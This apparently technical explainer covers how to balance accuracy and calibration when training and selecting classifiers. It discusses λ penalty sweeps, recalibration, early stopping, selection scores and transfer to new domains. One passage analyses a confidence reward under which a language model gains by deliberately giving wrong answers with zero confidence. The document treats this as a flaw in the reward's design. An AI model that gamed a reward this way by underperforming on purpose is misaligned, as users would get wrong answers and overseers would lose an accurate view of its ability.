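In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the HMDB51 videos, the penalty lowered the average confidence of wrong verdicts from 0.80 to 0.63 and barely changed the confidence of right ones. AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts rose from 0.883 to 0.903 with the penalty alone. Their explanation is that log loss keeps the combined confidence down on wrong verdicts, so training lowers the confidence of the overconfident source instead. This can happen only if training can change the sources.

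They don't report ECE. Accuracy was 86–87%, so the average confidences imply that the classifier was overconfident by about 7 percentage points without the penalty and 5 with it. That is a modest improvement, and because these figures are averages, overconfidence in some predictions could be offset by underconfidence in others.

A builder with fixed sources has good reason to avoid applying either penalty case by case. The assumption does hold for averages, because a calibrated classifier's mean confidence equals its accuracy, and making the best use of an extra source never lowers expected accuracy. In the clinic, mean confidence is 80% with one test and 80% with both. Comparing mean confidences over a large batch would therefore not penalize a calibrated combination, apart from noise, but would still penalize a fusion network that uses a good source poorly.

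## Choosing the balance between accuracy and calibration

Anyone who trains with a calibration penalty has to choose its weight λ, which determines how much accuracy they risk for better calibration. It is worth checking whether the two conflict before giving up any accuracy.

### Whether a trade-off has to exist

A classifier that always reported the true probability of each class, given its evidence, would be perfectly calibrated. It would also be as accurate as that evidence allows, because choosing the most probable class every time gives the highest expected accuracy. Any conflict between accuracy and calibration must therefore come from a limited model, limited data or the penalty itself.

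Suppose a source gives 100 patients a 55% probability of illness and another 900 patients 45%, but the shares who are actually ill are 55% and 5%. The builder can only shift all the log-odds by the same constant. Without a shift, the classifier is 91% accurate, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of its probabilities of illness is 0.36. A shift that lowers 45% to 5% also lowers 55% to 7%. This reduces ECE to 0.048, but the classifier now labels the smaller group healthy, so accuracy falls to 90%. If the builder can also multiply the log-odds by a constant, as in Platt scaling, the classifier can report 55% and 5%, with 91% accuracy and an ECE of zero.

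Limited data can have a similar effect, because a network that has memorized its training cases may become overconfident while its accuracy on new cases keeps improving.

A badly weighted penalty or reward can create a conflict even for an ideal model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a reward for language models that state a confidence q with each answer:

reward = α × Y + (1 − α) × (1 − (q − Y)²),

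where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on accuracy. For any α below 1, the best q for a given answer is its true probability of being right. But the model also chooses the answer. With α = 0.25, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.67 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.75. Honest answers come out ahead only if their chance of being right exceeds (1 − 2α)/(1 − α), which is two-thirds here. With α at 0.5 or more, a deliberately wrong answer never pays.

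### The claim of an accuracy threshold

Xiao and colleagues, whose penalty sets each band's target to its accuracy, argue that a trade-off between accuracy and calibration is unavoidable beyond a certain point. That point is the accuracy of what they call the target model, the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. They say a model below this threshold can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above it cannot be perfectly calibrated.

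The second statement is true by definition, since a more accurate model with zero ECE would be the target. It doesn't establish whether any model has accuracy above the threshold. For the usual top-label ECE, none seems to, because giving every verdict a confidence equal to the classifier's accuracy brings ECE to zero without changing any verdict. This works for any classifier that beats random guessing among its classes. Xiao and colleagues assume in their main theorems that a model can represent any probability distribution, and such a model could always make this adjustment. The threshold is then the highest achievable accuracy.

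A classifier can meet even stricter definitions of calibration, including full-vector calibration, without losing accuracy. For every case it labels "viral pneumonia", it can report as its probabilities the share of each disease among all cases with that label, and it can do the same for every other label. A label changes only if another disease is more common in its group, and in that case the change raises accuracy.

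The proofs by Xiao and colleagues also have a gap. They give a lower bound on how far a model's probabilities are from the target model's, but this is not a lower bound on ECE. A classifier that always outputs the base rate can be very far from the target and still have an ECE of zero.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that a network trained in a particular way and never recalibrated may be unable to reach its best accuracy and its best calibration together. Xiao and colleagues saw this in their models. Light fine-tuning gave accuracies of 45–66% and ECEs of 0.024–0.065, and heavier fine-tuning without a penalty raised both, to 83–91% and 0.088–0.122. They acknowledge that nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given type of network.

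### What happened when λ changed

Xiao and colleagues repeated the heavier fine-tuning with several values of λ. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE.

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.896, 0.088 | 0.841, 0.154 | 0.834, 0.090 | 0.437, 0.018 | 0.248, 0.000 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.832, 0.122 | 0.732, 0.162 | 0.602, 0.047 | 0.388, 0.105 | 0.229, 0.013 |
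| Olmo2-7B | 0.885, 0.100 | 0.843, 0.177 | 0.851, 0.099 | 0.490, 0.004 | 0.277, 0.003 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.909, 0.098 | 0.809, 0.132 | 0.830, 0.098 | 0.422, 0.037 | 0.267, 0.002 |

The figures give little support for their conclusion that moderate values such as λ = 1 can balance accuracy and calibration. At λ = 0.4, all four models were less accurate and worse calibrated than without the penalty. At λ = 1, Llama, Olmo2 and Mistral lost between 3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, and their ECE changed by less than 0.002. Only Vicuna became clearly better calibrated, and it lost 23 points of accuracy. At λ = 1.8, every model's accuracy was below 50%. With the penalty alone, the models were close to random guessing among four options, which is about 25% accurate and easy to calibrate.

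Xiao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the original models but not to the models fine-tuned with λ = 0, which would have been the most important comparison. Temperature scaling would have kept Llama's accuracy at 0.896. For three of the four models, the ECE at λ = 0 was already as low as at λ = 1, so temperature scaling would not have had to reduce it to match the penalty. For Vicuna, it would have had to remove about 61% of the calibration error, and it removed 58% in the original Vicuna model. A similar reduction after fine-tuning would give an ECE of about 0.05, with an accuracy of 83% instead of 60%. This is only an estimate, but applying temperature scaling to the fine-tuned models would have been an easy way to test whether the penalty was needed.

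Other studies of training for calibration found much smaller losses than those at high λ. *SanSi* (2026) compares ordinary supervised training of a decision model with reinforcement learning, using a reward that on average minimizes the Brier score. In three training runs, the reward lowered ECE from 0.099 to 0.093, from 0.100 to 0.071 and from 0.079 to 0.064, while accuracy changed by +0.3, −0.9 and −0.3 percentage points respectively. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that an agent in text-based games learned to give more useful confidence estimates without completing fewer tasks.

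### Choosing when to stop training

A trade-off can also appear when a builder selects among saved versions of one network. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, saved their predictions after every pass through the training data, and then chose one version with the score

Brier score + λ × error rate.

λ is the weight on accuracy, so a higher value favours correct verdicts over good probabilities. The Brier score alone can rank a wrong verdict above a right one if the right one had lower confidence, and with ten classes any λ above 0.4 prevents this. The table shows averages over four difficult ten-class tasks with few training images, wrong labels or both. Macro-F1 measures correct classification, giving every class equal weight.

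| λ | Macro-F1 | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| 9 | 0.653 | 0.247 | 1.270 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Every gain in macro-F1 came with worse calibration, and the gains are uncertain. Across eight combinations of data set and difficulty, raising λ from just above 0.4 to 0.9 improved macro-F1 by an average of 0.0036, with a 95% interval from −0.0020 to 0.0092. On a task with 47 classes, a higher λ did not improve macro-F1, and ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.019.

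Ahmadian measured the selected networks without recalibrating them. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain why that matters in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They split the validation loss into a calibration part and a refinement part and found that the two reach their lowest points at different times during training, so stopping at the lowest total loss is a compromise that is best for neither. Since recalibration can reduce the calibration part later, they recommend stopping when the refinement part is lowest.

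Suppose a network has these Brier scores at three points in training:

| Passes through the data | Calibration | Refinement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.117 |

The usual rule stops after 20 passes, when recalibration could lower the score to 0.098 at best. After 40 passes, the score is the worst of the three, but recalibration could lower it to 0.092.

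Refinement can't be observed directly, so Berta and colleagues estimate it by fitting a temperature after every training pass and recording the loss that remains. This gave lower test losses across several types of network and data. But a single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration, so the estimate of refinement includes any calibration error left over.

The same estimate can guide the choice of λ. Berta and colleagues suggest using it to tune any training setting, and they prove in a simplified model that calibration and refinement are best at different strengths of regularization. They also cite a 2021 result by Wang and colleagues that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. A penalty that improves the calibration of raw confidences may therefore add nothing once every candidate is recalibrated in the same way.

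### λ as an exchange rate

If candidates still differ after recalibration, a simple way to rank them is the selection score

accuracy − λ × ECE.

Here λ is an exchange rate. With λ = 0.4, the builder would give up 0.4 percentage points of accuracy to lower ECE by one point. Suppose there are three models:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Has the highest score when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | below 0.4 |
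| B | 0.88 | 0.04 | between 0.4 and 9.5 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | above 9.5 |

Model A's accuracy is 0.02 higher than Model B's, but its ECE is also 0.05 higher, so the two tie at λ = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. Models B and C tie at λ = 0.38/0.04 = 9.5. Model B is the best choice between these two values, including at λ = 1 and λ = 5.

This exchange rate differs from the λ in a training loss, which multiplies a penalty in different units and whose effect depends on the network and the optimizer. For the Vicuna model that Xiao and colleagues trained with λ = 1, accuracy fell by 0.231 and ECE by 0.075. That model is preferable to the unpenalized one only if one point of ECE is worth more than 3.1 points of accuracy. For Llama trained with λ = 1.8, the exchange rate would have to exceed 6.5.

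Recalibration can remove the trade-off between two models. If temperature scaling lowers model A's ECE from 0.09 to 0.03, A is better than B on both accuracy and ECE, and it has the best score at every λ up to about 13, above which C has the best score.

Choosing the model with the highest score can also exclude reasonable candidates. A fourth model with an accuracy of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.03 is better calibrated than B and more accurate than C, but no value of λ gives it the highest score. This is because it lies below the straight line between two other models on a plot of accuracy against ECE, and such a model never has the highest weighted sum.

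### A ceiling, a proper score or the cost of decisions

One alternative is to set a ceiling on ECE and choose the most accurate model below it. With a ceiling of 0.03, that would be the fourth model. A ceiling is easy to explain and suits a contract or regulation that states a limit, but there is no agreed value. *Socrates Loss* treats an ECE below 0.10 as acceptable for less critical tasks and says that the right level depends on how much risk the application can tolerate. Small differences in how ECE is measured can also decide whether a model passes. The lightly fine-tuned Llama model of Xiao and colleagues had an ECE of 0.024 with ten bands and 0.044 with 14, so it would pass a ceiling of 0.03 with ten bands and fail with 14.

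Both the selection score and the ceiling favor uninformative confidence. Suppose training with a penalty produces a classifier that gives every verdict 88% confidence and is right 88% of the time. The unpenalized classifier is the overconfident one from the earlier example. It reports 99% confidence for 800 cases and gets 98% of them right, and it reports 70% confidence for 200 cases and gets 58% of them right. A wrong verdict is five times as bad as passing the case to a person, so the system acts only when confidence exceeds 80%.

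| Measure | Penalized | Unpenalized | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.880 | 0.900 | Unpenalized |
| ECE | 0 | 0.032 | Penalized |
| Accuracy − ECE | 0.880 | 0.868 | Penalized |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.067 | Unpenalized |
| Cost per 1,000 cases | 600 | 280 | Unpenalized |

The penalized classifier acts on every case and makes 120 errors, which cost 600. The unpenalized one acts on 800 cases and passes on 200. Its 16 errors cost 80 and the passed cases cost 200, for a total of 280. Both the selection score with λ = 1 and a ceiling of 0.03 would select the penalized classifier, which costs more than twice as much.

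Calibration affects this cost only when it changes a decision. If the unpenalized classifier reported 85% for its 200 doubtful cases, the system would act on them too, and its 100 total errors would cost 500. Recalibration would bring the cost back to 280. ECE doesn't take the decision threshold into account, so it can't show whether miscalibration changes a decision. Ahmadian cites a 2026 proof by Schneider and colleagues that metrics such as ECE can't be aligned with a benefit that adds up case by case.

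When the losses from different outcomes are known, the average loss of the resulting decisions is the best basis for the choice. This average has to include the loss from abstaining and be calculated with the decision rule the system will use. When the losses are unknown, or several users will apply different thresholds, a proper score is better. The selection score remains useful for showing what a preference for calibration implies, as in the Vicuna example.

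### A procedure for choosing

The following order avoids paying for calibration that recalibration would have provided free.

1. Divide the labelled cases into four sets, for training, fitting corrections, choosing a model and the final test. Keep all the cases from one patient, or all versions of one question, in the same set.
2. Write down the selection rule before seeing any results. If it is a cost, list the costs. If it is a ceiling, fix the bands.
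3. Train the classifier without a penalty and recalibrate the combined output. This is the baseline.
4. Train with several values of λ, for example 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and repeat each with several random starting points. Apply the same recalibration to every result.
5. Plot accuracy against ECE on the selection data, with an interval for each model. Discard models that another model clearly beats on one measure and at least matches on the other.
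6. Apply the selection rule to the remaining models. If the best penalized model isn't clearly better than the baseline, keep the baseline.
7. Test the chosen model and the baseline once on the final test set, and again on cases from any new setting where the classifier will work.

The plot in step 5 is a Pareto plot, which keeps only the undominated models. In the sweep by Xiao and colleagues, the plot for Llama would keep λ = 0, λ = 1.8 and the penalty-only model, and drop the two values in between. *Socrates Loss* recommends plotting every pass through the training data instead of only the last, since calibration can vary greatly between passes. The plot should show results before and after recalibration. If the undominated models spread out along a curve before recalibration and bunch together afterwards, most of the apparent trade-off came from errors in confidence that recalibration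 can remove.

The intervals must reflect the number of independent results, which is easy to get wrong. In Ahmadian, comparing the two values of λ over 90 pairs of results gave a p-value of 0.034 after correction for testing two scores, but many of those pairs came from the same training run or the same task. Using one average for each of the eight tasks gave a p-value of 0.50.

The final test matters because the best of many candidates usually looks better than it is. On 2,000 cases, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If ten models are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.2 points more accurate than it is. Testing all ten on the same cases reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

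A penalty can still be the right choice after this comparison. *Socrates Loss* points out that recalibration needs labelled cases that may not be available. Recalibration also leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the correction is lost when another team starts a new classifier from those weights. In a combined classifier, a penalty may also help the fusion network detect conflicts between sources that a single correction of the output can't represent. If it does, the proper score after recalibration should be better.

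### Whether the benefit transfers

An accuracy gain that seems to justify worse calibration on one kind of data may not carry over to another. Xiao and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training. On the subjects used in training, heavier fine-tuning with λ = 1 was 15 to 19 percentage points more accurate than light fine-tuning without a penalty. On ARC-Challenge, the difference was at most 1.4 points, and the heavier version had a higher ECE for all four models.

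A related problem is that a model trained to predict its own accuracy may learn a shortcut that works only on familiar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this with ten open-weight language models. Before a model answered a multiple-choice question, an added component predicted the probability that the model would give to the right option. On whole topics held out from training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 when they asked models without this training how confident they were.

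The trained confidence followed both accuracy and consistency, which is how strongly a model prefers one answer over the rest, whether or not that answer is right. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, confidence correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84) on held-out arithmetic, but more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on held-out medical topics. The arithmetic topics resembled the training questions much more closely than the medical ones did.

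Consistency is a good guide as long as a model's consistent answers are usually right. On questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option, the trained confidence was far too high. That confidence also never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Yax and colleagues found that models learn to follow consistency early in training and that this carries over to other data sets, but that they learn to follow accuracy later, and only for questions similar to the training data.

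This is especially dangerous for a system that combines several language models. If they share an error, they all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and training in a different domain won't have lowered that confidence. The study covers only fairly small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger ones may do better. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) also reports that training a model's confidence on whether its answers were correct loses its advantage over other methods in a new domain.

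*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a procedure close to the one above, recalibrating every model before comparing them. It compares the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score against a new method called CARE. After a Platt-type correction fitted to 500 or 1,000 training examples, the Brier-based reward had the lower ECE on questions like those used in training, while CARE's ECE was equal or lower on other question sets. CARE also had the lowest or joint lowest Brier score in every setting, although choosing by ECE on familiar questions would have favoured the Brier-based reward.

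Recalibration has the same weakness, and applying a correction to new data can make the confidences worse. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) fitted corrections on one set of questions and tested them on others. The table gives the Brier scores for histogram binning; lower is better.

| Tested on | No correction | Fitted on MMLU | Fitted on MMLU-Pro | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on PopQA |
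|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.195 | 0.439 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.184 | 0.255 | 0.461 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.242 | 0.148 |

Corrections transferred well between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are similar multiple-choice tests. But in five of the 12 transfers to a different set of questions, all involving the factual question set PopQA, the correction made the Brier score worse than no correction. A version that used features of the model's written reasoning did worse than no correction in only one of the 12, so richer information about each case can help a correction transfer.

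Another approach is to train a separate model to judge the answers, which doesn't change the original model's accuracy. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested such a judge on versions of a model from different stages of training. Its ECE ranged from 0.092 to 0.119 on versions other than the one used to train it. It helped less consistently on some models trained with a different method.

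Some changes of setting affect calibration more than others. *Zuse* (2026) describes a decision model for European languages whose calibration error was low when all tasks were pooled but averaged 0.100 when measured separately on 14 data sets. On comparable questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied between languages by little more than would be expected by chance. The model therefore needed much more recalibration for a new task than for a new language on a familiar task. For a combined classifier, a new hospital, scanner or mix of missing sources may be closer to a new task than to a new language. A few hundred labelled cases from the new setting are usually enough to check the signed gap and refit a temperature, and the choice of λ can wait until that correction has failed.
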